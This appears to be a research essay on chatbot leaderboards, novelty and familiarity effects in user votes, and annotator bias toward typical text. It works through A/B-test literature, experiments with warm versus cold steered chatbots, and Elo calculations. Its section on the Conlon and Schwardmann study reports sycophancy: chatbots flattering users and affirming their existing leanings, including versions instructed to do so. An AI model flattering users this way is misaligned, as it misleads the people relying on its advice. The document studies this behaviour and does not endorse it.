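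The same thing can happen to a chatbot's rating. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its opponent, and the two are compared in 100 decisive votes a day. The new model wins 58 votes on the first day by luck, then 50 on each of the next four days.

| Day | Wins that day | Cumulative win rate | Apparent lead (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 58.0% | 56 |
| 2 | 50 | 54.0% | 28 |
| 3 | 50 | 52.7% | 19 |
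| 4 | 50 | 52.0% | 14 |
| 5 | 50 | 51.6% | 11 |

The last column is cumulative, so it looks like a novelty effect wearing off even though no voter's taste has changed. Ratings that pool all votes since launch are cumulative in the same way. Plotting each day's votes separately shows one odd day followed by a flat line, whereas a real novelty effect would normally decline more slowly.

Daily plots don't fully remove the problem, because people pay most attention to models with striking launches. A model that is as good as its opponents wins at least 58 of its first 100 votes about 7% of the time by chance. If a site added 30 such models a year, about two would start this well, and both would seem to fade as their win rates fell back toward 50%.

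### How common real novelty effects are

Kohavi and colleagues found that most of Microsoft's experiments had stable effects. They found none in which novelty or primacy turned a statistically significant effect into a significant effect in the opposite direction. Novelty effects did occur, as when MSN began opening Hotmail in a new tab. Users were probably surprised and tried the link several times, but the long-term effect was still positive, and Microsoft kept the change.

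*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants agreed that novelty effects are common, meaning that the size of an effect often shifts after the first few days. They also agreed that reversals are rare, but they did not agree on how often the shifts would change a decision. One platform discards the first few days of data as a precaution.

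The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Microsoft team was warning against seeing trends in a few days of noisy data, while the workshop was describing what companies see in longer tests. Both conclude that an early winner usually remains a winner. In a Netflix analysis of 200 tests, cited by Sigerson and colleagues, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

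A novelty effect that exaggerates an improvement is a bigger problem for a leaderboard than for a product team. The team mostly needs to know whether a change helps, while a model's rank depends on how large its lead is. At Pinterest, adding notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run, so the team would have made the right decision either way. If a chatbot's 30-point lead shrank in the same proportion, it would fall to about 11 points, and the model could drop several places among closely ranked rivals.

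The exceptions, in which an early result reverses, are more likely when a company changes the quality of what people see. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Conversely, a chatbot style that is immediately appealing but not very useful could win votes at first and lose them later.

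All these estimates rest on limited evidence. Long experiments are expensive, and companies usually stop a test early if its effect is very large in either direction. Sigerson and colleagues say there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time.

In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) predict a test's long-run effect from older experiments whose effects followed a similar path in the first weeks. They tested the method on 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, using the first 20 days to predict the effect on day 55. Treatment effects there were generally steadier over time than the underlying behavior. A leaderboard with enough past launches could try something similar by checking how much comparable early leads shrank.

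*Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (Wang, Huang and Han, 2025) addresses experiments whose first participants may differ from those who arrive later. Its method detects when the sample has become representative and adjusts estimates made before then. Applied to 600 experiments on the Chinese platform WeChat, it raised the rate of correct positive decisions by 28 to 37% and cut false positives by 17 to 29%. People who vote on Arena during a model's launch week may likewise differ from later voters.

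### What carries over to chatbot votes

A product test follows the same people over time and controls which version they get. An Arena vote is usually a single encounter. The site chooses the two models, but it does not control what the voter has read before and mostly has no record of it.

That history could matter for a long time. In one search experiment at Microsoft, users' behavior still differed about three weeks after a 47-day test ended. In another test, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and they had not fully recovered three months after the test ended. Chatbot voters probably carry over habits from other products in the same way, and Arena has no control group with a different history.

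In a pairwise vote, anything that affects both answers equally, such as the time of year, mostly cancels out. This is an advantage over an A/B test, where each user sees only one version and the company needs a control group to remove such effects. Users' growing familiarity with one model's style does not cancel out, because it doesn't affect both answers equally.

A leaderboard could use difference-in-differences to look for a novelty effect. Suppose a new model beats an unchanging reference model in 60% of decisive votes at launch and 56% eight weeks later, while an old model's win rate against the same reference rises from 50% to 51%. In log-odds, the new model has lost 0.164 and the old one has gained 0.040, so the new model has fallen by 0.204 relative to the old one, or about 35 Elo points.

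Attributing those 35 points to novelty assumes that the two win rates would otherwise have moved in parallel. Random assignment makes this plausible in an A/B test, but here the comparison is between models, and a change in the mix of users may affect their win rates differently. If launch-week visitors ask more coding questions and the new model is especially good at code, its lead will shrink when they leave, even if nobody's opinion of it has changed.

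Google's design avoids this assumption, but it requires an experiment. A site could randomly assign returning voters to see either many or few answers from a model over several weeks, then give both groups the same blind battles between that model and a fixed opponent. If the model won 54% of votes from the group that had seen many answers and 58% from the group that had seen few, the learned effect would be about −28 Elo points. Detecting this difference with 80% power would take roughly 2,400 decisive votes from each group. Trials that assign people to repeated chatbot use come closer to this design than any leaderboard does.

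Either method would measure only the net result of learning, so fading novelty and growing familiarity could still hide each other.

Chatbot companies are better placed than leaderboards to run these tests. They have logged-in users, know how much each person has used the product, and can randomly assign some users a new model or new instructions. Sigerson and colleagues note that the long-term effects of such changes may also be hard to predict. But a company's test would compare versions of its own chatbot, usually by how much people use it, and would not show how the chatbot's style fares against a rival's in a blind vote.

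### The data a leaderboard would need

| Data | Why it is needed | What Arena's data offers |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent voter identity | To follow one person from early votes to later ones | An anonymous identifier based on network address |
| Exposure history | To separate readers who know a style from those who don't | Earlier battles on the site, but no use elsewhere |
| Staggered introduction of models | To compare new and experienced readers in the same week | Chance differences in which models each voter has met |
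| Frozen comparison models | To rule out changes in the models themselves | Many dated snapshots and models with fixed weights |

Some of this is already public. LMArena's 2023 *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* contains 33,000 conversations, each with its full text, vote, timestamp and anonymized user ID. The much larger log that Chen and colleagues used omits the text but also has timestamps and identifiers. They could follow 24,508 identifiers for at least a month on its frozen pairs.

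A network address identifies a person only roughly, because a whole office may share one and a phone may change its address several times a day. Such errors make the learned effect look smaller than it is. If 30% of the people counted as new readers were experienced readers with a new address, a true learned effect of 28 points would appear as about 20.

Voters' past exposure to a model is harder to reconstruct. Arena picks the models at random, so voters with the same number of battles differ by chance in whether they have already seen a particular one. This creates a small natural experiment, but the differences in exposure are tiny. If Arena drew evenly from 100 models, only about a third of people with 20 battles would have seen a given model, most of them just once. One answer is unlikely to make a style stop feeling new, and someone who uses the same model at work may read dozens of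 its answers a day.

Arena could create a larger difference in exposure by withholding a new model from a random half of its returning voters for a month. It could then show the model to everyone and compare the two groups' votes from the same week. If voters used the model outside the site, that would weaken the contrast between the groups but would not favor either one, because voters were assigned at random.

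A simpler option is to ask voters which chatbot they use most. This would give a rough history of their exposure, but that exposure would not be randomly assigned. People may have chosen a chatbot because they already liked its style, so a tendency to vote for it could reflect their original taste as much as the effect of reading its responses every day.

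## Controlled experiments on "new" labels and repeated chatbot use

Researchers, unlike leaderboard operators, can randomly assign people to be told that a chatbot is new or to talk to it every weekday for a month. Four recent experiments are relevant, although none asked people to vote blind between rival developers' models.

### Identical tools with different labels

Ma and colleagues gave 48 people four pairs of tools: two computer mice, two keyboards, two search engines and two AI chatbots. The tools in each pair worked identically and differed only in superficial features, such as color and font, and in whether they were labeled "old" or "new". Every participant tried all four pairs and said after each one which version they preferred.

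Someone might choose a version because they like its color or tried it last. The researchers therefore counterbalanced which color carried the "new" label, which version came first and where it appeared, and the order of the four tools. These influences cancel out across the group, so a consistent lead for the "new" version should come from the label.

The largest share preferring the "new" version was 77%, compared with about 50% expected if the label had no influence. With 48 people, that share is uncertain by roughly 12 points either way, and the largest of several results is usually partly due to luck. It is also the highest figure across all the tools, so it is not an estimate for chatbots.

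A 77% share would equal a lead of about 210 Elo points, but applying that number to a leaderboard would be misleading. People who compare two identical tools have almost nothing except the label to base a choice on. Two chatbots usually give answers that differ in substance, so the label should matter less.

The "new" label raised ratings of the search engines by up to 7.1%. Participants rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other, which Ma and colleagues present as one way labeling inflated ratings. This result is harder to interpret because people nearly always rate what they prefer more highly, so the gap would exist even if nobody had noticed the label.

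For example, suppose everyone rates two identical chatbots at about 5, with random variation that has a standard deviation of half a point, and prefers whichever they happened to rate higher. The preferred chatbot then scores 5.28 on average and the other 4.72, a gap of 12%. Chatbot ratings are likely to vary somewhat in this way because the same model can answer the same question well once and badly the next time.

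The label could still have affected which chatbot people chose without clearly changing the average ratings. If 60% had preferred the "new" chatbot, and everyone had rated their favorite 11.6% higher, the "new" chatbot's average rating would have been only about 2.3% higher, a difference that an experiment with 48 people could easily miss.

Labels also affected how well people performed. Participants missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse, and their error rate was up to 7.2% lower on the "new" keyboard, while their speed changed less. Ma and colleagues also measured technology readiness, a person's general inclination to embrace new technology. It predicted how skilled people were with the tools, but the label still influenced the judgments of people who scored high on it.

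### Expectation and demand effects

A "new" label can change people's answers in two ways. In an expectation effect, people believe the new version will be better, and the belief changes what they notice or feel, much as a placebo can relieve pain. In a demand effect, people guess which answer the researcher hopes for and give it, regardless of what they experienced.

Ma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Dell and colleagues that suggests a demand effect. Participants compared two identical alternatives and shifted their preference toward the one they believed the researcher had created. People who test prototypes may well assume that the researcher made the "new" one, so some of the 77% could be politeness.

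Politeness is a less natural explanation for the lower error rates, since giving a flattering rating is easier than hitting more targets. But participants who wanted to please the researcher might have concentrated harder with the "new" mouse, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

Expectation effects appear in other fields too. According to medical research that Ma and colleagues review, a treatment usually seems more effective when doctors present it as new and experimental than when it serves as the control. They also cite Kosch and colleagues, who told people that a system contained sophisticated adaptive AI. This raised people's expectations and changed their evaluations, although the AI gave them no help.

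People's expectations of a chatbot can change how it replies. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers told some people that a chatbot was caring and others that it was trying to manipulate them. The first group's conversations became increasingly positive, and the second group's became more negative. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so people who expect a caring partner and write warmly will probably get warmer replies. Likewise, someone who expects a new model to be brilliant may give it more careful instructions and get better answers.

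On Arena, where votes are blind and no researcher is watching, expectations can matter only if voters think they recognize a model. Suppose one voter in ten recognizes the new model, and these voters choose it 77% of the time while everyone else splits evenly. The new model would win 52.7% of the votes and lead an equally good rival by about 19 Elo points. This is probably an overestimate for that level of recognition, because the 77% comes from the largest effect in the experiment and Arena's answers differ in content.

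Developers who test a new version on their own staff or customers are less protected against bias from "new" labels. If they tell participants which chatbot is the update, part of its lead may come from that announcement, and a larger sample will not remove this bias.

### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

A label makes something seem new without changing how familiar it is, so researchers studying familiarity need people to use the same chatbot repeatedly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 89% completed the study.

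The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed interest in the user, while relationship-avoiding versions were cold and formal. All versions came from one model, Llama-3.1-70B, so differences in underlying ability could not explain the results.

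To make the versions, Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector. While a language model writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, known as activations. A steering vector is a fixed pattern that researchers add to these numbers to strengthen one trait:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets the strength and direction of the vector's effect. At +1 the chatbot is most relationship-seeking, at 0 the model is unchanged, and at −1 the researchers subtract the vector, which makes the chatbot cold. They used five versions across this range. In a preliminary test with 297 people, relationship-seeking behavior increased with λ while the text stayed coherent. A written instruction to "be warm" could have produced a similar style, but participants could have overridden it by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

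Each participant used a chatbot with only one level of warmth, which either could or could not draw on their earlier conversations. Participants were randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy debates. After every conversation, they rated how engaging, likeable and helpful it was on scales from 0 to 100, which produced 37,556 ratings of each quality.

In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher for engagingness than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. These two trends account for the whole change:

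gap in session 20 = 11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4 points

The gap narrowed by about 3.2 points because people became less enthusiastic about the warm versions, and by about 3.6 points because they came to appreciate the cold versions more. A study of only the warm versions would have found a fading novelty effect but missed the larger part of the change.

On helpfulness, by contrast, the warm versions scored only 0.22 points higher over the month (95% confidence interval −1.85 to 2.29), and this difference did not change significantly over time. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people got used to the pleasure of a warm chatbot while their judgment of its usefulness stayed the same. However, the warm and cold versions had nearly equal helpfulness scores at the start, so there was hardly any difference for repeated use to reduce. A style that seems more helpful at first might still lose that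 advantage with repeated use.

Helpfulness ratings for emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to those for political ones, or about 5 points over the month, which shows that these ratings could change. People may have run out of personal matters to discuss or found that talking about them did not help much. Whether the chatbot could use earlier conversations made no difference to any of the three ratings.

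### Changed tastes or changed standards

The two trends resemble the novelty effect and the growth of liking through exposure. But the researchers varied warmth without independently varying how new each version felt. People may have tired of jokes and professed feelings because large amounts of them are annoying, even to someone who expects them.

Most participants had presumably used other chatbots too. Kirk and colleagues measured 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to see where existing products fell on their scale. The models had become more relationship-seeking over time, and the median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.28, so a mildly warm chatbot was probably the most familiar kind, and both extremes were unusual. People liked moderately warm versions best and reacted less well to the warmest. This could reflect a familiarity bias or a taste for moderation, and the trial can't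 distinguish between them.

People's standards may also have changed without any change in their tastes. Each participant rated only one version. After two weeks with a cold chatbot, people may find an ordinary polite reply engaging and rate it 60 instead of 55, while those who used a warm chatbot may come to find its friendliness unremarkable. Both groups' ratings would then move toward the middle, even if everyone would still choose the warm answer in a side-by-side comparison.

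A change in people's standards, like a shift in Helson's reference level, would mostly cancel out in a pairwise vote, but a change in their taste would not. Suppose warmth gave a model a 40-point lead among new readers. If their taste changed and the lead shrank by as much as the ratings gap did, about 15 points would remain after 20 sessions. If only their standards changed, the lead would still be about 40 points.

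Kirk and colleagues argue that the short-term preferences developers use for training overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behavior in the long run. Participants' ratings support this for enjoyment. A vote after one exchange resembles the first session, when the warm versions had their largest advantage. How much that vote would change with experience depends on how much of the later convergence in ratings came from changes in participants' tastes.

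Enjoyment and attachment also did not move together. Each week, the researchers asked participants how sad they felt when conversations ended. This sadness rose by about 1.9 points per week across all versions, and faster for warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Their sense that the chatbot understood them declined over the same period. People can therefore enjoy a chatbot less and still be sorry to lose it, which may help explain reactions to the retirement of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many users were attached to.

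### Keeping or changing the chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked people directly whether they wanted to stay with a chatbot. Their study was mainly about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and support their existing beliefs. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Before most decisions, they discussed the problem with a chatbot for about three minutes.

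The researchers randomly assigned each conversation to either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2, and to either ordinary instructions or ones that also told the chatbot to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. Participants knew that chatbots might differ in style, but not which model or instructions their chatbot used.

After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted to use the same chatbot or a different one in a future conversation. One of these choices took effect for a randomly chosen 1% of participants, which gave everyone a small reason to answer honestly. Participants chose the same chatbot 65% of the time.

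This pull toward the current option is stronger than it may seem. When a participant asked for a different chatbot, the researchers changed both the model and the instructions. Someone leaving an ordinary GPT-5.2 would get a more sycophantic GPT-4o, and someone leaving that GPT-4o would get the ordinary GPT-5.2. All four combinations of model and instructions were about equally common. If everyone had known both options and agreed on which was better, they would have stayed about half the time.

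A small extension of the Bradley–Terry model can separate this pull from the quality of the models:

log-odds of staying = s + (quality of current chatbot − quality of the alternative)

Participants kept GPT-5.2 about 5.6 percentage points more often than GPT-4o. Because they kept their current model 65% of the time on average, this corresponds to roughly 67.8% for GPT-5.2 and 62.2% for GPT-4o. The tendency to keep the current model is then about 0.62 in log-odds, or 108 Elo points. This is about five times as strong as the preference for GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o, which is about 0.12, or 21 points.

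That tendency may be rational, since participants knew the current chatbot but not what they would get instead. They rated their conversations at about 3.5 out of 5 for both usefulness and enjoyment, so many were satisfied and had little reason to risk an unknown alternative. Three minutes is also probably too short to get used to a style. The result looks more like status quo bias or ordinary caution than familiarity bias, so it is weak evidence about blind votes.

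People preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o without knowing that it was newer, as in a blind vote, so a "new" label can't explain the result. They also rated it 0.18 points more useful and 0.12 points more enjoyable on a five-point scale. Better advice is a plausible reason, though its style may also have felt fresher than GPT-4o's, or more familiar to people who used recent models at home.

Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. They also chose to keep it 1.5 percentage points less often, although this difference could be chance. The ordinary version was already flattering. It gave more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them, and it was more sycophantic than about 65% of the 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested. These results agree with Kirk and colleagues' finding that moderate warmth appeals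 more than a large amount.

### Friendly and direct styles

If people tire of a style through use, experienced chatbot users should react to it differently from beginners. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) reports data that come close to testing this. Participants had eight minutes to find an embassy on a city map. To get directions, 155 of them asked a friendly version of a chatbot called NAVI and 157 asked a direct version, while 158 received written instructions instead.

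Users were more satisfied with the conversation when they had the friendly version, averaging 101.9 against 95.9 on a scale from 19 to 133. The scale comes from research on conversations between people, and some of its items come close to measuring friendliness, such as whether NAVI "genuinely wanted to get to know me". A warm chatbot should therefore score higher even if users don't consider it a better guide.

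On more general questions, the two styles did not differ significantly.

| Statement, rated from 1 to 7 | Friendly | Direct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation felt natural and human-like | 5.12 | 4.92 | 0.24 |
| NAVI effectively helped me solve the task | 6.16 | 5.98 | 0.32 |
| I would have preferred to ask a human | 3.79 | 3.94 | 0.43 |

Each participant saw only one style, so none of these questions measures a preference between the styles. The last question comes closest, but it compares NAVI with a person. The groups were slightly smaller than the 170 to 180 people Derner and colleagues calculated they needed to detect a modest effect. The results therefore don't rule out a small preference for either style.

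The helpfulness ratings also did not reflect a difference in performance. About 76% of people with the friendly version found the embassy, compared with 62% of those with the direct one. Participants rated NAVI's help without ever learning whether they had chosen the right building. Arena's voters are often in the same position when they ask a question whose answer they can't check.

Friendliness may not have caused the better performance. The researchers told the friendly version to repeat its directions patiently if the user got confused, and told the direct version not to suggest any clarification. These instructions affect both the tone and the amount of information people get. People with written instructions did best.

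Earlier research that Derner and colleagues review suggests that experienced users care more about efficiency, while beginners respond better to friendly support. If so, the friendly version's advantage should be smaller among people who use chatbots often. The experiment recorded how often participants used chatbots, on a seven-step scale from "never" to "all the time". The statistical models adjusted for this frequency but included no test of whether it changed the effect of style. They did include such a test for gender, which showed no reliable difference between men and women.

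Frequency of use did predict satisfaction in general. Each step up the scale added 2.6 points, for a predicted difference of about 15 points between people who never use chatbots and people who use them all the time. That is more than twice the effect of style. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that people who used AI at least weekly rated their conversations 0.49 standard deviations more enjoyable than less frequent users did.

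This goes against a simple version of the boredom theory, in which heavy users should be the least satisfied. But people who enjoy chatbots use them more, and people who get bored may stop. Kirk and colleagues avoided most of this problem by assigning people to a chatbot and following them for a month.

### Connecting repeated use to blind votes

With little extra work, the four-week trial could have used Google's approach of showing the same thing to people with different past exposure. At the end, all participants could have read the same unlabeled pairs of warm and cold answers and chosen the better one in each pair.

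The votes would show whether the ratings converged because people's tastes changed or because their standards did. If people had tired of warmth, those who had used a warm chatbot would choose warm answers less often than those who had used a cold one. If only their standards had changed, both groups would choose warm answers about equally often. A third group with no assigned chatbot would show whether any difference came from boredom with the warm style or growing appreciation of the cold one.

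Such a test is feasible. Detecting a four-point difference requires about 2,400 decisive votes per group, which is two or three per person if each of the two groups has 1,000 people. Each person should cast a few more than that, because one person's votes tend to be similar and so carry less information than votes from different people.

The pairs should also include answers from different developers' models. Kirk and colleagues changed one trait of one model, which makes the cause clear but leaves its practical importance uncertain. Rival models' answers also differ in accuracy, length and how well they follow instructions, so a change in people's taste for warmth could decide many votes between two versions of Llama but very few between rival models.

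## Whether annotators favor typical text

Someone who asks a chatbot five times for a joke about coffee may get the same joke five times. Researchers call this mode collapse. After training on human preferences, a model often falls back on a few stock answers even though it could give many. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (October 2025, published at ICML 2026) that this happens partly because annotators prefer conventional text and training amplifies that preference.

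### Typicality as part of the reward

Their model splits the score that an annotator gives an answer into usefulness and typicality:

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log p(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the score, or reward, and u is the answer's true usefulness. The probability of the answer under a base model, a language model trained to predict text but not yet trained on human preferences, is p(y | x). The last term, ε(x), covers anything that depends only on the prompt, such as an annotator's dislike of the topic, so it cancels out when annotators compare two answers to the same prompt.

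The weight α measures the bias toward typical text. If α is positive, annotators tend to prefer the more predictable of two equally useful answers, and if it is zero, they reward only usefulness. α applies to a measure that is the same for every reader, unlike the familiarity weight f in the earlier choice model.

### The estimate from HelpSteer

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, an early dataset in NVIDIA's series. About 200 American annotators scored its 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). Zhang and colleagues treated helpfulness as the reward and correctness as the true usefulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, they tested whether the more typical answer tended to score higher for helpfulness. They measured typicality as the average log-probability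 per token (a word or part of a word).

The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Each estimate has a margin of 0.07, which is far too small for chance to explain the result. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of scoring higher for helpfulness, equivalent to a win rate of about 59% and a lead of 61 to 67 Elo points. Zhang and colleagues also report an effect of 17 to 19 percentage points, which is the difference in win rate between an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival and one that is one standard deviation more typical.

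They repeated the analysis on 28,283 pairs, including those with unequal correctness, and adjusted for the difference. The estimates of α fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49.

The lead would probably be smaller on a leaderboard. HelpSteer has about four answers per prompt, or roughly 55,000 possible pairs, nearly twice as many as the larger analysis used. Most of the pairs it left out were presumably ties, in which both answers got the same helpfulness score. If half of all pairs were ties and each tie counted as half a win, as on Arena, the lead would shrink to about 30 points.

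HelpSteer's annotators also scored each answer independently rather than choosing between two. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that HelpSteer had only one annotator per answer, so the two scores in a pair may come from different people. That adds noise, but it would not by itself create a preference for typical text.

### What equal correctness leaves out

Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or relevance. HelpSteer's coherence scores, which cover clarity and consistency of expression, correlate with helpfulness at 0.63. Zhang and colleagues did not adjust for these scores.

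Coherence and typicality are hard to separate. The HelpSteer team automatically measured the coherence of chatbot answers using perplexity under a base model, with lower perplexity meaning a more coherent answer. Perplexity is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability per token, so it falls exactly when Zhang and colleagues' measure of typicality rises. The HelpSteer team therefore treats a high average log-probability as evidence of quality, while Zhang and colleagues treat it as evidence of bias.

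This overlap is likely because NVIDIA generated all four answers to each prompt with a single 43-billion-parameter model, sampling words partly at random. An improbable answer might be original, but it might also contain an odd word or go off topic, and annotators would be right to mark down those faults.

A modest correlation between typicality and clarity could explain most of the result. Suppose that, among equally correct answers, the correlation is 0.3 and each standard deviation of clarity triples an answer's odds of winning. Annotators who cared only about clarity would then appear to favor typical text by about 0.28 in log-odds per standard deviation of typicality, compared with the estimate of 0.35 with Llama.

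Adjusting the analysis for the coherence scores would be a simple check, but it could understate the bias, because annotators who like typical text may also rate it as more coherent.

Correctness scores are also rough. When NVIDIA began collecting HelpSteer2 under similar guidelines, agreement between annotators on correctness was only 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some HelpSteer pairs with equal correctness scores were therefore not equally correct. If accurate statements tend to be more probable under a base model, part of α reflects differences in accuracy that the scores didn't capture.

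Length may also contribute. Words late in a text are usually easier to predict because more context comes before them, so longer answers tend to have a higher average probability. Longer answers in HelpSteer also scored slightly higher for helpfulness (correlation 0.20). Length can have a much larger influence elsewhere. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), about 66% of annotators' above-chance preference for the better output was associated with length.

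A preference for conventional prose is hard to distinguish from a preference for clear prose. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared texts by human scientists with versions that a language model had tried to improve. They tended to prefer the model's versions, especially for clarity and excitement, though some clearly trusted the human originals more. If the model's versions are also more typical, an analysis like Zhang and colleagues' would count this preference as bias, even though clarity is a good reason to prefer a text.

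### Other preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler check on four more datasets. They drew 2,500 pairs from each and counted how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one under a base model. They used five base models, so each dataset has a range of results.

| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred answer was more probable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
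| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | A mixture of sources | 58.8–61.7% |

With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two points either way, so the lowest figure could be due to chance. The rest are above 50%, and larger base models generally gave higher rates.

Only two of the datasets are based entirely on human judgments, and one of those has the weakest results. UltraFeedback records GPT-4's preferences, so it can't show a human bias. It still matters for training because AI judges may also favor predictable text.

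This check also does not control for quality. In HelpSteer2, correctness correlates with helpfulness at 0.94, so the preferred answer is usually the more correct one. The answers came from several generations of NVIDIA's models, an outside model and human writers. If the better models wrote more predictable text, typical answers would often win even if annotators were unbiased.

Zhang and colleagues chose the simpler check because most of these datasets have no correctness score separate from helpfulness. HelpSteer2 has one, and it would support a better version of the original test. At least three people scored every answer, and each rated both answers to a prompt one after the other. Agreement between their correctness scores also rose substantially by the end of the project, to 0.79. If α stayed near 0.6 in HelpSteer2 after adjusting for correctness and coherence, the case for a real bias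 would be much stronger.

### How training could amplify the bias

Developers train a chatbot to earn high rewards without moving too far from the model they started with. Zhang and colleagues use the standard form of this goal, which subtracts a penalty from the average reward:

average reward − β × KL(trained model, base model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The weight β sets how costly it is to move away from the base model. The trained model that does best on this goal gives each answer a probability proportional to

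p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Replacing r with the three parts of the reward splits the exponential into three factors. The usefulness term becomes exp(u/β). The typicality term becomes exp((α/β) log p), which is the same as p raised to the power α/β. The prompt term multiplies every answer by the same amount, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The result is proportional to

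p(y | x)^γ × exp(u(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If annotators have no typicality bias, γ is 1, and equally useful answers keep the proportions they had in the base model. Any positive bias α makes γ greater than 1, which moves probability toward answers that were already common.

For example, two jokes might be equally good, with base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If γ is 2, their weights become 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing each by the total gives about 69% and 31%.

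| γ | More typical joke | Less typical joke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

The less typical joke would keep its 40% only if it were better by 0.41 × α in reward, enough to offset the bias. Typicality therefore has the most influence when many answers are about equally good, as with jokes and stories. When there is one correct answer, as with a sum, that answer's advantage in usefulness should easily outweigh the bias.

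Mode collapse could also have other causes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines prompts for which a model should pick each option equally often. More than 94% of calls produced the same option, and the paper traces this to the stage of training that teaches models to follow instructions. On some prompts, the model favored one option by more than a million to one. If a base model had favored that option only 60 to 40, γ would have to be about 35 to produce such odds. If the base model had favored neither option, no value of γ could produce them, because equal probabilities stay equal when raised to the same power.

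To get more varied answers, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers with a probability for each. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as output from direct requests. The result shows that trained models can still produce varied answers, but not why they usually don't, so it is little evidence on whether annotators favor typical text.

### Whether the estimate fits the formula

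It would be wrong to put the HelpSteer estimate of α, 0.57, straight into the formula, and Zhang and colleagues don't do this. If β is 0.1, the calculation would give a γ of 6.7 and move the two jokes from 60–40 to 94–6.

The estimate of 0.57 applies to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. HelpSteer's answers average 497 characters, or roughly 120 tokens. For two answers of that length, a difference of 1 in total log-probability is a difference of 1/120 per token. Dividing 0.57 by 120 gives an α of about 0.005 for the formula, which makes γ about 1.05. The split between the two answers would move from 60–40 to about 60.5–39.5.

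The same conversion gives a larger γ for shorter answers. It would be about 2.1 for a five-token answer, such as the name of an American state. But this assumes that annotators respond to typicality in a five-token answer as they do in a full paragraph, and HelpSteer's answers are much too long to test that.

The value of α also depends on the units of the reward. Zhang and colleagues measure α in the log-odds that one answer outscores another. Reward models trained on comparisons use the same kind of scale, but NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 reward models predict scores from 0 to 4. Doubling all rewards without changing β would also double α/β, even though the annotators' tastes had not changed.

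The formula also assumes that training penalizes distance from the same base model that defines typicality. Developers often start instead from a model already trained to hold a conversation. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Llama that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The probabilities used for typicality and for the penalty then come from different models, so they don't combine into a single power.

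Despite these problems, Zhang and colleagues are right that, under their assumptions, any positive α sharpens the trained model. The size of the effect is still unknown, and it could be very small for answers of a paragraph or more.

### Unexpected but apt quotations

In other settings, people choose the less predictable option by a wide margin. In *What Makes an Ideal Quote?*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a system that suggests quotations for a piece of writing. It looks for quotations whose meaning fits the passage but whose key words become harder to predict once the passage is known.

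The researchers showed 100 people short passages, each with two quotations that the researchers had checked for fit. One came from their system and the other from an older system that mainly matched meaning. Participants said which quotation they would use if they were the author. They chose the less expected one in 78% of cases and the other in 17%, with no clear preference in the remaining 5%.

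The same people also filled gaps in passages by choosing among three quotations, and they favored novelty only when the quotation made sense. They picked an unexpected but apt quotation 67% of the time, an apt cliché 18%, and an unexpected quotation that fitted poorly 15%.

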